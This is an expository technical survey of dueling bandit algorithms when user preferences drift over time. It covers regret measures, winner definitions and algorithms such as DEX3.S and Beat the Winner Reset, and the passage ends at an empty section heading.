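# Dueling bandits when user preferences change over time

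## Learning from pairwise choices, and two ways a preference can change

The dueling bandit problem models learning from choices between two options. In each round a learner, usually software, shows a user two items and sees only which one the user prefers. Over many rounds it tries to find the best item while showing poor ones as rarely as possible. Yisong Yue, Thorsten Joachims and their co-authors introduced the problem in 2009 with search engines in mind, and researchers have since applied it to recommendation and tuning language models.

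The word "bandit" comes from slot machines, which are nicknamed "one-armed bandits". In the older multi-armed bandit problem, a learner pulls one of several arms at a time and receives a numerical reward. A dueling bandit learner instead receives a choice between two options, because in many settings nobody can supply a trustworthy number. People score things inconsistently and find it easier to say which of two they like more. Even these comparisons are noisy. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the labelers in a 2022 project by Ouyang and co-authors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

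Most of the theory assumes that the user's tastes are fixed, but tastes change for two reasons, which call for different mathematics. They may change with outside circumstances, as when people want different films in December than in July, or in response to what the learner shows the user.

### The duel and the preference matrix

The learner has K options, called arms, and plays for T rounds. In round t it picks two arms, a_t and b_t, which may be the same, and observes only which arm won. The probability that arm a beats arm b in round t is P_t(a,b), and the table of all these probabilities is the preference matrix P_t. The matrix is unknown to the learner, except that P_t(a,b) and P_t(b,a) add up to 1 and an arm played against itself wins with probability 1/2.

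Take three films, with invented numbers. Each entry is the chance that the film in the row beats the film in the column.

| | Comedy | Thriller | Documentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Thriller | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Documentary | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The gap between two arms, δ_t(a,b) = P_t(a,b) − 1/2, measures how strongly the user prefers a to b. The comedy has a gap of 0.05 over the thriller, and the thriller has a gap of 0.40 over the documentary. The number of duels a learner needs to tell two arms apart grows roughly as one over the square of the gap, so the first pair takes about 64 times as many duels as the second. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, prove that when every gap has the same size, identifying the best of K arms with a given confidence takes, in the worst case, a number of duels proportional to K divided by the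 gap squared.

### Which arm is best

When payouts are numerical, the best arm is the one with the highest average payout, but there are several competing definitions of "best" when the feedback consists of comparisons.

The most common one is the Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other arm with probability above 1/2. In the table this is the comedy, which beats the thriller narrowly and the documentary comfortably. But a Condorcet winner may not exist. Suppose the learner serves three equally common kinds of user and meets one at random each round. One kind ranks the films A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three kinds prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each of these preferences holds with probability 2/3. Every film loses to another film more often than not, so there is no Condorcet winner, even though each user's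 ranking is consistent.

Such cycles occur in realistic settings. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, drew random subsets from a public collection of 136 search-ranking methods and simulated the clicks of users looking for general information. The share of subsets in which one method beat all the others fell rapidly as the subsets grew. Even so, most work on dueling bandits assumes that a Condorcet winner exists, as *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) acknowledges.

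One alternative to the Condorcet winner is the Borda winner, the arm with the highest chance of beating an opponent drawn uniformly at random from the other arms. A Borda winner always exists, though arms may tie, as all three do in the cycle. It can differ from the Condorcet winner. In the table, the comedy's average is (0.55 + 0.70)/2 = 0.625 and the thriller's is (0.45 + 0.90)/2 = 0.675, so the thriller is the Borda winner because it beats the documentary 90% of the time. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, consider this an advantage, arguing that the Borda winner can reflect the underlying preferences better and tolerates estimation errors. Its weakness is that it depends on which other arms are available. If we add three exact copies of the thriller, the comedy's average becomes 0.58 and each thriller's becomes 0.57, so the Borda winner changes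 even though nobody's taste has. The Copeland winner, the arm that beats the largest number of others, is also sensitive to copies.

Dudík and colleagues proposed a definition without that defect, the von Neumann winner. It is a lottery over arms. If the lottery picks arm a with probability w(a), then it must satisfy

Σ_a w(a) P(a,b) ≥ 1/2 for every arm b,

which means that no arm can beat it more than half the time. In the cycle, the lottery that gives each film a one-third chance qualifies. Against A, for example, it wins with probability (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2.

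A von Neumann winner always exists. Suppose two players each secretly choose an arm, and the two arms then duel. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is a value v such that the row player has a lottery that wins with probability at least v against any choice, and the column player has a lottery that keeps the row player's chance of winning to at most v. The game is the same when the players swap roles, so v must be 1/2, and the row player's lottery is a von Neumann winner. Where a Condorcet winner exists, it is also the only von Neumann winner. In practice, the lotteries tend to include few arms. Among more than a million matrices that Dudík and colleagues sampled from the search-ranking data, none required a lottery over more than five arms, and the great majority required only one or three.

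### Regret, and why its growth rate matters

Researchers score a learner by its regret, the total loss it builds up relative to a benchmark. Suppose for now that the matrix is fixed and has a Condorcet winner c. Showing arm a costs its gap to the winner, δ(c,a). A duel involves two arms, so the two costs need combining, and the literature does this in two ways:

- strong regret in a round is the average, [δ(c,a_t) + δ(c,b_t)]/2;
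- weak regret in a round is the smaller of δ(c,a_t) and δ(c,b_t).

In the film table, a duel between thriller and documentary has strong regret (0.05 + 0.20)/2 = 0.125 and weak regret 0.05. A duel between comedy and documentary has strong regret 0.10 and weak regret zero. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) traces the averaged form to Yue and Joachims in 2009 and the weak form to Yue and co-authors in 2012. Definitions vary somewhat. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) uses "strong" for the regret of the worse arm, and some papers assign a regret of 1 to any imperfect round instead of using the gaps.

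*Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) explains when each form of regret fits. Weak regret suits a food delivery app that suggests two restaurants, because the app has done its job if one of them is the user's favorite. Strong regret suits a search engine that mixes the results of two ranking methods on one page, because the page is worse whenever either method is poor. Under weak regret, a learner can keep its best guess in one slot and test challengers in the other, which adds no regret when that guess is right. Chen and Frazier's algorithm uses this approach, and its expected total weak regret stays below a constant however long it runs. Under strong regret, the worst-case total must grow at least in proportion to K log T for any algorithm.

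Under strong regret, only a duel between the best arm and itself incurs no regret, and its outcome is a coin toss that carries no information. This does no harm if preferences are fixed, but if they change, a learner that has settled on dueling one arm against itself will never detect the change.

Theorists state regret guarantees in big-O notation. Regret is O(√T) if, for large T, it stays below some constant times √T. The symbol Ω marks the corresponding lower bound, and a tilde over the O means that the bound leaves out logarithmic factors. Most importantly, regret should grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round shrinks. A learner that always picks films at random from the table loses about 0.083 per round, so its regret is linear and doubles when T doubles. A learner with regret √T has lost 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so its average loss per round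 has dropped from 0.01 to 0.001.

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, define sublinear regret in just this way, as regret divided by T going to zero. It counts as learning because mistakes have a minimum price. In the film table any duel that includes something other than the comedy costs at least 0.025 in strong regret, so an average loss that tends to zero forces the share of such duels to zero as well. For fixed preferences with a Condorcet winner, the best possible worst-case rate is of order √(KT), according to Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*

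### When the best arm moves

Once P_t varies with t, there is a further choice to make about the benchmark. Static regret compares the learner with one fixed arm over all rounds. Dynamic regret compares it with the best arm of each round. If c_t is the Condorcet winner in round t, strong dynamic regret is

DR(T) = Σ_t [δ_t(c_t,a_t) + δ_t(c_t,b_t)]/2.

*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an example of how much the two can differ. There are two arms, and arm 1 always beats arm 2 in the first half of the rounds and always loses to it in the second. A learner ignores this change and duels arm 1 against itself in every round.

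The learner's static regret against arm 1 is zero. Against arm 2, it gains 1/2 per round for T/2 rounds and then loses 1/2 per round for T/2 rounds, so the total is also zero. Its dynamic regret is zero in the first half and 1/2 per round in the second, for a total of T/4, which grows linearly with T. Over 1,000 rounds that is 250 out of a possible 500. A learner that switched arms at the right moment would have dynamic regret of zero and static regret of −250 against either arm. Static regret can therefore show that a learner has done better than any fixed arm, but a guarantee of low static regret does not require the learner to follow the change.

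Dynamic regret has the opposite problem, since no learner can keep it sublinear without some limit on change. Kleine Buening and Saha argue this with an opponent who picks the worse of the two matrices for whatever pair the learner shows. The same is true if a fair coin toss decides, independently in each round, which matrix applies. If the learner shows the same arm twice, it loses 1/2 with probability 1/2. If it shows both arms, one of them is always the loser, and the average loss is 1/4. The expected loss is therefore 1/4 per round either way, and past outcomes don't help predict the next toss, so every algorithm has expected dynamic regret of T/4. Suk and Agarwal built a family of three-arm environments in which every duel looks like a fair coin toss, and proved that any algorithm has dynamic regret of at least T/8 in at least one of them.

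Every positive result about dynamic regret therefore relies on some limit on change, such as how often the preferences switch or how far they move in total, and the guarantee weakens as that limit rises.

### Change from outside and change from the duels

A budget limits how much preferences change but doesn't specify why they change. Exogenous drift is change that would have happened whatever the learner had shown. Kleine Buening and Saha motivate their work with this kind of drift, noting that preferences over films may shift with the season or other outside influences. Endogenous drift is change that the learner's choices cause. Suppose a user initially chooses the documentary over the comedy 30% of the time, and each showing of the documentary raises this figure by one percentage point. After 21 showings, the user would choose the documentary 51% of the time, but a learner that drops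 it after ten poor results would never reach that point.

Drift is exogenous if the sequence of preference matrices would have been the same had the learner run different duels over the same months. Formally, exogenous drift makes P_t a function of t and outside randomness, while endogenous drift makes it depend also on the earlier pairs (a_1,b_1), …, (a_{t−1},b_{t−1}). A real user may well show both, and it is often impossible to separate them using the record of a single run. For example, if a user's preference for a documentary grows in winter while the learner happens to be showing many documentaries, either kind of drift could explain the change.

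Online learning theory describes this distinction in terms of an adversary that sets the environment, which means only that a guarantee must hold in the worst case. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of preferences before the first round, possibly at random, as in the coin-tossing environment. An adaptive adversary may let later preferences depend on what the learner has done. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines the distinction formally for ordinary bandits. The loss in round t is in general a function of all actions up to t, and the adversary is oblivious if the loss depends only on the current action. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes adaptive adversaries as the usual model for cases where an algorithm's actions may alter its environment.

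Seasonal taste therefore fits an oblivious adversary, and acquired taste needs an adaptive one. But a regret bound that holds against every adaptive adversary is not enough for acquired taste, because its benchmark uses only the payoffs that actually occurred. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) calls regret ambiguous in this setting, because a player who had stuck to one arm throughout might have faced different payoffs. In the documentary example, a learner that shows only the comedy has zero dynamic regret, because the comedy was ahead of the documentary in every round that took place. Counting the alternative history in which the user came to prefer documentaries requires a different measure, policy regret.

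Much current work avoids these questions by assuming that preferences are fixed. Wang and Ding (June 2026) assume one fixed matrix and outcomes that, given the chosen pair, don't depend on the past. Deb and colleagues (October 2026) likewise let the chance of winning depend on the pair shown and not on anything earlier. Ben Yahmed and colleagues derive all preferences from a reward function that never changes. The assumption is natural if the goal is to find the best arm quickly, but it rules out both kinds of drift.

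Akash and colleagues allow the preference matrix to vary from round to round, and their algorithms work without advance information about whether it will. Their Condorcet results, however, require that one arm remain the winner throughout and that the environment choose its matrices without regard to the algorithm's past choices. Their guarantees therefore cover preferences that change because of outside influences, but not those that change in response to the duels.

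## Arbitrary preference sequences with a fixed benchmark, 2014 to 2021

Before 2014, nearly all theory of dueling bandits assumed one fixed preference matrix. Researchers dropped that assumption using tools from ordinary bandits, where some algorithms could already handle rewards that change arbitrarily from round to round. The best known is EXP3, which Peter Auer and co-authors published in 2002. EXP3 gives every arm a weight, picks arms at random in proportion to the weights, and raises the weight of an arm that earns a reward. With K arms and T rounds, its expected regret is O(√(KT ln K)) for any sequence of rewards, measured against a fixed benchmark, the single arm that would have earned the most over the whole run. The early work on changing preferences also used a fixed benchmark.

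### Sparring

EXP3 needs a numerical reward, but a duel produces only a winner. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) addresses this with a method called sparring, which runs two ordinary bandit algorithms, one for the left side of the duel and one for the right. Each algorithm picks an arm, the user chooses between the two arms, and the winning algorithm receives a reward of 1 and the losing one 0. If one arm beats all the others, each algorithm does best by settling on it.

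Ailon and colleagues compared sparring with four other algorithms in 16 simulated settings, with six arms and up to 32,000 rounds. Sparring did best in all of them, but they could not prove a bound for fixed preferences and called the method a heuristic. Neither side faces fixed rewards, even if the user's taste never changes, which makes a bound hard to prove. In the film table, the thriller wins 90% of its duels while the other side shows the documentary, but 45% after the other side switches to the comedy. Theory for fixed rewards doesn't cover this case, and the two sides might conceivably get stuck on poor arms.

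EXP3 avoids the problem because its guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards. This makes arbitrary preferences easier to analyze than fixed ones. Ailon and colleagues stated that sparring keeps the regret bound of the two algorithms it runs when those algorithms can handle arbitrary rewards, but they omitted the proof for lack of space.

### One score per arm

Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot (2015) studied the same setting in detail in *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits*. Before the first round, the environment fixes a utility x_t(a) between 0 and 1 for every arm in every round. The learner earns the average utility of the two arms it shows, but observes only how they compare. Their algorithm, REX3, uses one set of weights to choose both arms, raising the winner's weight and lowering the loser's. They proved that its regret is O(√(KT ln K))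 and that no algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than √(KT). In simulations with search-engine data, REX3 had lower regret than sparring with EXP3 on every dataset.

Giving each arm one score per round is a strong restriction. It ranks all the arms, so preferences cannot form a cycle within a round. Under the linear rule that Ailon and colleagues used, arm a beats arm b with probability (1 + x_t(a) − x_t(b))/2, so gaps must also add up. The film table contains no cycle but still breaks this rule. The comedy's gap over the thriller is 0.05 and the thriller's gap over the documentary is 0.40, so the comedy's gap over the documentary would have to be 0.45, but it is 0.20.

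The proof for REX3 also assumes that the learner observes the utility difference x_t(a) − x_t(b), which is richer feedback than a duel normally gives. If all utilities are 0 or 1, this difference amounts to a win, a tie or a loss, but otherwise the learner also finds out how much better the winner was. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, objected that this is closer to an ordinary bandit than to a choice between two options.

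### DEX3.P: sparring with a proof

Saha and Gupta allowed any sequence of preference matrices, including cyclic ones, with only a win or a loss as feedback. Their algorithm, DEX3.P, is sparring between two copies of a modified EXP3, which they call the row player and the column player. The row player picks a_t and the column player picks b_t. Static regret against a fixed arm j is

SR(j) = Σ_t [δ_t(j,a_t) + δ_t(j,b_t)]/2.

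Each player keeps its own weights W_t(k), all equal to 1 at the start, and every round has four steps:

1. The player turns its weights into probabilities, p_t(k) = (1 − γ) W_t(k)/Σ_i W_t(i) + γ/K. The second term keeps every arm's probability at γ/K or above.
2. Each player draws an arm and the two arms duel. A player's reward r is 1 if its arm wins and 0 if it loses.
3. The player estimates what every arm would have earned. The estimate ĝ_t(k) is (r + β)/p_t(k) for the arm it played and β/p_t(k) for each of the others.
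4. It updates the weights: W_{t+1}(k) = W_t(k) exp(η ĝ_t(k)).

The division in step 3 makes up for the rounds in which the player did not try an arm. If we ignore β, an arm that the player picks with probability 0.1 gets a credit of 10 for each win. Since the arm is played in about one round out of ten, its credits average out to its true chance of beating the opponent's arm. Statisticians call this importance weighting. The estimates are right on average but noisy, and a bad run could make a good but rarely played arm look poor.

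The β term guards against this by adding an upward bias of β/p_t(k), which is largest for the arms the player is least likely to pick. Saha and Gupta prove that, with high probability, no arm's estimated total then falls far below its true total. Their bound therefore holds with high probability for a single run, not just on average over many runs.

The settings are β = √(ln K/(KT)), η = β/2 and γ = 2ηK. With 10 arms and a million rounds, γ is about 0.005, so each player picks an arm uniformly at random roughly once every 200 rounds.

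The proof splits the regret of the duel between the players:

- the row player's regret is Σ_t [P_t(j,b_t) − P_t(a_t,b_t)];
- the column player's regret is Σ_t [P_t(j,a_t) − P_t(b_t,a_t)].

Since P_t(a_t,b_t) and P_t(b_t,a_t) add up to 1, these two sums add up to twice SR(j). For example, suppose the row player shows the thriller and the column player shows the documentary, with the comedy as benchmark. The row player's regret is 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20, because the thriller is more likely to beat the documentary than the comedy is. The column player's regret is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. The strong regret of the duel is half the sum of the two, or 0.125.

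Each player's regret is now an ordinary bandit regret, which compares its wins with the wins that arm j would have had against the same opponents. For the row player, the column player's choices are part of an arbitrary sequence of rewards. These choices depend on earlier duels, so each player faces an adaptive opponent, which differs from facing a user whose preferences react to the duels. The EXP3 analysis bounds each player's regret by order √(KT) up to logarithmic factors, so the same bound holds for the duel.

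This argument does not require a Condorcet winner. It extends to lotteries because the regret against a lottery is a weighted average of the regrets against its arms. DEX3.P therefore also competes with the von Neumann winner of the average preference matrix.

### Why the Borda benchmark is slower

In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) had already allowed arbitrary preference matrices, but they used a different benchmark, the arm with the highest total Borda score over all rounds. They chose Borda scores because, they argued, requiring one Condorcet winner in all rounds would defeat the purpose of letting preferences change. The regret in each round is the benchmark arm's score minus the average score of the two arms shown.

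The paper that introduced Dueling-EXP3 proves that the algorithm's expected regret is at most 6(K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), and that no algorithm can do better than order K^(1/3) T^(2/3). With K = 10 arms and T = 1,000,000 rounds, K^(1/3) T^(2/3) is about 21,500, while √(KT) is about 3,200.

The rate is slower because estimating an arm's Borda score requires duels with every other arm, including bad ones. In the film table, the thriller is the Borda winner only because it does so well against the documentary. To find this out, the learner has to show the documentary, whose own score is 0.20, and each duel between the two adds 0.675 − (0.675 + 0.20)/2, or about 0.24, to the regret.

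The proof of the lower bound generalizes this. Half the arms are good and half are bad. Arms within the same half beat each other with probability 1/2, and a good arm beats a bad one with probability 0.9, except that one special good arm does so with probability 0.9 + ε. The special arm is the Borda winner, but duels between two good arms give no information about which one it is. To identify it, the learner must duel good arms against bad ones, and each such duel adds about 0.2 to the regret.

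Detecting a difference of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² duels for each good arm, so the search adds regret of about K/ε². A learner that gives up the search and settles on an ordinary good arm incurs regret of about ε per round, or εT in total. If the adversary sets ε = (K/T)^(1/3), up to a constant, both options lead to regret on the order of K^(1/3) T^(2/3).

The same difficulty appears inside Dueling-EXP3. To estimate a Borda score from a duel, it must correct for the probability of both picks, so it divides by the product of two probabilities where DEX3.P divides by one. Up to constants, its regret is at most

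γT + (log K)/η + ηKT/γ,

where the first term is the cost of random exploration and the last comes from noise in the estimates. A small γ makes the estimates very noisy and a large one wastes rounds. The best balance gives the T^(2/3) rate. With DEX3.P the noise term is only ηKT, so it can explore much less. For 10 arms and a million rounds, Dueling-EXP3 makes a uniformly random pick about once in 35 draws.

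The construction with good and bad arms uses a single fixed preference matrix, so this rate arises even when preferences do not change. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) contains a similar lower bound, of order d^(2/3) T^(2/3), for fixed preferences that depend on d features of the options.

Saha and colleagues get a much better regret rate when the changes are mild enough. They assume that one arm's average Borda score so far exceeds every other arm's by at least Δ in every round. The learner can then show random pairs until one arm is clearly ahead, and show only that arm afterwards. It can safely stop exploring because the assumption rules out any later change that would overturn the lead. Its regret is of order (K/Δ²) log(KT) with high probability.

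### Handling fixed and changing preferences with one algorithm

Algorithms designed for arbitrary preference changes can have higher regret than necessary when preferences are in fact fixed. In simulations by Gajane and colleagues with fixed preference matrices, the regret of REX3 and sparring grew like √T, while the regret of algorithms designed for fixed preferences grew like log T. Ideally, one algorithm would have both guarantees without being told which case applies, which bandit theorists call a "best of both worlds" result.

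Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, obtained the first one for general dueling bandits. They observed that the split into two players' regrets works for any pair of bandit algorithms, provided those algorithms can handle an adaptive opponent. They then inserted an algorithm by Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin that was already best of both worlds for ordinary bandits. The result, Versatile-DB, has expected regret of at most 4√(KT) + 1 against any fixed arm, for any sequence of preference matrices. If the matrix is fixed and has a Condorcet winner c, its regret is also of order

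Σ_{k≠c} (log T)/δ(c,k).

For the film table, their full formulas give a limit of about 1,770 over a million rounds if preferences are fixed and about 6,930 if they are arbitrary. Over 100 million rounds, the limits are about 2,250 and 69,300.

The logarithmic bound follows from comparing two expressions for the same regret. With fixed preferences, an arm k that a player picks with probability p adds p·δ(c,k) to the regret on average. The analysis of Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm also limits the regret from that arm in round t to about √(p/t). A large p would push the regret above this limit, so p has to shrink. The arm therefore adds at most about 1/(t·δ(c,k)) per round, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T.

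This gives sparring the kind of guarantee that Ailon and colleagues had conjectured, but only if each side uses a suitable algorithm. It also improves on earlier bounds for fixed preferences, which grew with K² or with one over the square of the smallest gap. If an adversary falsifies outcomes in an otherwise fixed environment, the bound rises by 2C, where C is the total amount of tampering with the Condorcet winner's results. Temporary departures from stable preferences therefore have a limited effect.

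In 2026 Akash and colleagues extended these results to multi-dueling bandits, in which the learner shows m arms at once and sees only the winner. Their reduction, MetaDueling, fills the m places with copies of just two arms. Some contests are between copies of the same arm, so the better arm wins less often than in an ordinary duel, but still more often than the other. With four places, for example, an arm that wins 70% of ordinary duels wins about 63% of the time. Running Versatile-DB on this feedback at most doubles its bound for changing preferences, to 8√(KT) + 2, and keeps the logarithmic rate for fixed ones. The result still assumes that the same arm is the Condorcet winner throughout.

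Akash and colleagues took a different approach for Borda scores, because such a winner may not exist. Gajane, in *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* (2024), had defined the benchmark for this case as the arm with the highest total Borda score, and his algorithm reached the T^(2/3) rate. The 2026 algorithm, SA-MiDEX, initially treats preferences as fixed. It measures every pair, eliminates weak arms, and keeps running occasional random duels as a check. If the results for any pair drift too far from the first measurements, it switches permanently to an EXP3-style method. Ignoring the dependence on K and the gaps, its regret grows like log² T if preferences are fixed and like T^(2/3) if they are arbitrary. Akash and colleagues list competing with a changing sequence of winners as an open question.

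### What a fixed benchmark misses

In the earlier example with two arms, a learner with zero static regret had half the maximum possible dynamic regret. With more arms, the share can be larger. For example, if each of ten films is the favorite for a tenth of the rounds, the favorite always beats every other film, and the rest beat one another half the time, then each film beats each other film in half the rounds overall. A learner that picks both films uniformly at random therefore has zero expected static regret, but its expected dynamic regret, measured against the current favorite, is 0.45 per round, or 90% of the maximum of 0.5.

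Simulations by Saha and Gupta show a milder version of this effect. They let the entries of the preference matrix drift randomly and compared DEX3.P and REX3 with a learner that picked arms uniformly. As they added arms, the uniform learner's static regret fell slightly, because a fixed arm that does well throughout became harder to find.

Plain EXP3 can also be slow to respond to a switch, because it bases its weights on each arm's total over all past rounds. If one film has led another for 100,000 rounds and the preference then reverses, the new favorite needs about another 100,000 rounds for its total to catch up. The bias term in DEX3.P keeps the algorithm choosing neglected arms and may shorten this delay, but the √(KT) bound holds even if it doesn't. Saha and Gupta call competing with a fixed arm a "modest" goal, and the same paper changes the weight update to obtain DEX3.S, which competes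 with a changing benchmark.

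## The first guarantees against a moving best option, 2021 to 2022

Saha and Gupta proved the first dynamic regret bounds for dueling bandits in 2021, using DEX3.S, a variant of DEX3.P. A few months later, Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, proposed three algorithms for preferences that stay constant between abrupt changes. In both papers, preferences change for external reasons. Saha and Gupta mention the time of day and the season, and Kolpaczki and colleagues give the example of several people sharing one music account.

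### Two measures of change

The number of preference switches, S_P, is the number of times the preference matrix changes at all:

S_P = Σ_{t=2}^{T} 1[P_t ≠ P_{t−1}],

where the bracket equals 1 if the two matrices differ and 0 if they are the same. Total variation, V_T, adds up the sizes of the changes, taking the largest change in any entry of the matrix each time:

V_T = Σ_{t=2}^{T} max_{a,b} |P_t(a,b) − P_{t−1}(a,b)|.

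If the comedy's chance of beating the thriller falls from 0.55 to 0.45 overnight, S_P rises by 1 and V_T rises by 0.10. If the same fall takes place in 100 steps of 0.001, V_T still rises by 0.10, but S_P rises by 100. S_P therefore suits sudden changes and V_T suits slow drift. Since no entry can move by more than 1 at a time, V_T never exceeds S_P. Both measures also count changes that don't matter to the learner, such as a change in the thriller's chance of beating the documentary while the comedy beats both.

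Both numbers describe the run that took place. If showing the documentary makes the user like it more, S_P and V_T depend on how often the learner shows it. Nobody could then state either number in advance as a fact about the user, though an upper limit might be possible. This matters because the best bounds in both papers require knowing in advance how much preferences will change.

### How DEX3.S recovers after a switch

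DEX3.S keeps the row player and the column player of DEX3.P and changes only the weight update:

W_{t+1}(k) = W_t(k) exp(η ĝ_t(k)) + (e/T) Σ_i W_t(i),

where e is about 2.718. In every round, each arm receives a fraction e/T of the player's total weight, however badly it has done. With T = 100,000 that is about 0.003% of the total.

Such a small fraction is enough because weights grow exponentially. Plain EXP3 lets an arm fall behind without limit, but in DEX3.S each arm keeps a share of the weight of at least about 1/T. The logarithm of its weight is therefore never more than about ln T, or 11.5, below the leader's, no matter how long the old favorite stays in front. With the value of η in the example below, this is a deficit of about 5,100 wins.

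The proof divides the run into S stretches, within each of which the benchmark arm stays the same. It then applies the usual EXP3 analysis to each stretch, as if the algorithm had just started and given the benchmark arm a share of 1/T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total regret is at most

S/η + ηKT.

The first term is the regret from catching up at the start of each stretch, and the second comes from exploration and noise. With a larger η, the players react faster but are more sensitive to chance results. If S is known, setting η = √(S/(KT)) balances the two terms and gives a bound of order √(SKT). If S is unknown, Saha and Gupta set η = 1/√(KT), and the bound becomes S√(KT).

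For K = 10 arms, T = 100,000 rounds and S = 5 stretches (four switches), the regret bound is about 2,240 if the learner knows S and 5,000 if it doesn't. The largest possible regret is 50,000. Both bounds omit the constants and logarithms from the proof. With those included, the bound for known S exceeds 50,000, so it guarantees nothing for a run of this length. For a million rounds it is about 40% of the maximum, and the percentage keeps falling as the run gets longer.

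Because only the benchmark arm has to stay the same within a stretch, S can be smaller than S_P + 1. If the comedy remains the favorite while the other films change rank, those changes do not add a stretch. But benefiting from this requires knowing the smaller number when setting η.

### Slow drift

If preferences move a little in every round, the best arm could in principle change at any time, and S could be as large as T. With 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, √(SKT) would then be about 316,000, far above the maximum regret. For this case Saha and Gupta prove a bound that uses V_T instead, of order

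V_T^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3).

The argument divides the run into blocks of B rounds. The best arm may change within a block, but if preferences move little, one fixed arm is nearly as good as the changing best arm. Using a fixed benchmark in each block adds at most 2B·V_T to the regret over the whole run. With T/B blocks, the bound for known S gives T√(K/B) for the remaining regret. Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second, and the two are roughly equal when B = K^(1/3) (T/V_T)^(2/3).

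With K = 10, T = 100,000 and V_T = 5, blocks of about 1,600 rounds give a bound of about 7,900, again without constants and logarithms. The blocks appear only in the proof, and the algorithm never restarts. It uses V_T only to choose η, so it needs V_T before the first round.

### Why no algorithm can do much better

Saha and Gupta show that both rates are the best possible, up to logarithmic and constant factors. To prove this for the √(SKT) rate, they divide the run into S stretches and pick a new Condorcet winner at random for each. The winner beats every other arm with probability 1/2 + ε. Arm 1 is a decoy that beats everything except the winner, also with probability 1/2 + ε, and the remaining arms are evenly matched. Until the learner has tried the winner in many duels, the decoy looks like the best arm.

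There are K − 1 candidates, and checking each takes on the order of 1/ε² duels, so the search takes about K/ε² rounds. If ε is of order √(SK/T), the search takes about as long as a whole stretch. What the learner finds in one stretch does not help it in the next, so it loses about ε per round for most of the run, or about √(SKT) in total.

The proof for V_T uses the same environment, but each new winner changes matrix entries by up to 2ε, which uses up part of the budget. The adversary does best with blocks of the same length as in the upper bound and ε of order (K·V_T/T)^(1/3). Multiplying ε by T gives the V_T^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3) rate. The printed proofs set ε 16 times too large and use the wrong power of K in the block length, but correcting these errors doesn't change the rates.

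In these proofs, which option is best at each point does not depend on the duels. The lower bounds therefore hold even if all drift is exogenous, and they also apply to any broader model that includes exogenous drift as a special case.

### Beat the Winner Reset

Kolpaczki and colleagues write M for the number of constant stretches and assume that each has a Condorcet winner. They count regret more strictly than Saha and Gupta. Their weak regret is 1 in any round where neither arm is the current winner, and their strong regret is 1 unless both arms are the current winner. Regret measured by gaps is never larger than these counts, so upper bounds on the counts also apply to it.

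Their algorithm for weak regret, Beat the Winner Reset, is a series of matches between an incumbent and a challenger:

1. It picks a random arm as the incumbent and puts the others in a queue in random order.
2. The arm at the front of the queue challenges the incumbent, and the two duel until one of them reaches a target number of wins.
3. The winner of the match becomes or remains the incumbent, and the loser goes to the back of the queue.
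4. The target rises a little if the incumbent won, and falls back to its starting value if the challenger won.

The target depends on a counter c, which starts at 1 and goes up by one with each successful defense. If g is the smallest gap between a Condorcet winner and any other arm in any stretch, the target is

ln(c(c+1)e²)/(4g²) − 1/2, rounded up.

With g = 0.1, an incumbent needs 67 wins in its first match, 95 in its second and 168 in its tenth. These targets are high enough that a Condorcet winner, once it becomes the incumbent, has at most a 1/e chance (about 37%) of losing any later match in the same stretch. While it remains the incumbent, weak regret is zero whichever arm it faces.

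After a switch, the new favorite moves up the queue and has a better than even chance of winning each match. Its match against a long-standing incumbent may be long, but not extremely long, because the target grows only logarithmically with c. In the older algorithm Beat the Winner, which Peköz, Ross and Zhang published in 2020, the target rises by one after every match and never resets, so after 1,000 matches it is about 1,000 wins. In the new algorithm, if g = 0.1, the target is 395 wins when the incumbent has won 999 matches in a row.

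If preferences never change, the expected weak regret of Beat the Winner Reset is at most 20K log K/g², regardless of how long it runs. With M stretches of constant preferences, the 2022 paper gives a bound of 21KM log(K + T)/g². *Piecewise-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Hüllermeier and Bengs, 2024), a revised version, raises the constant to 22. For K = 10, M = 5 and g = 0.1, the revised bound grows very slowly with the number of rounds, T, but exceeds T until T reaches about 1.6 million.

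The algorithm does not need T or M, but it does need g to set its targets, as the revised version states explicitly. This is demanding because g is the smallest gap in any stretch, including those that have not started yet.

### Watching for changes

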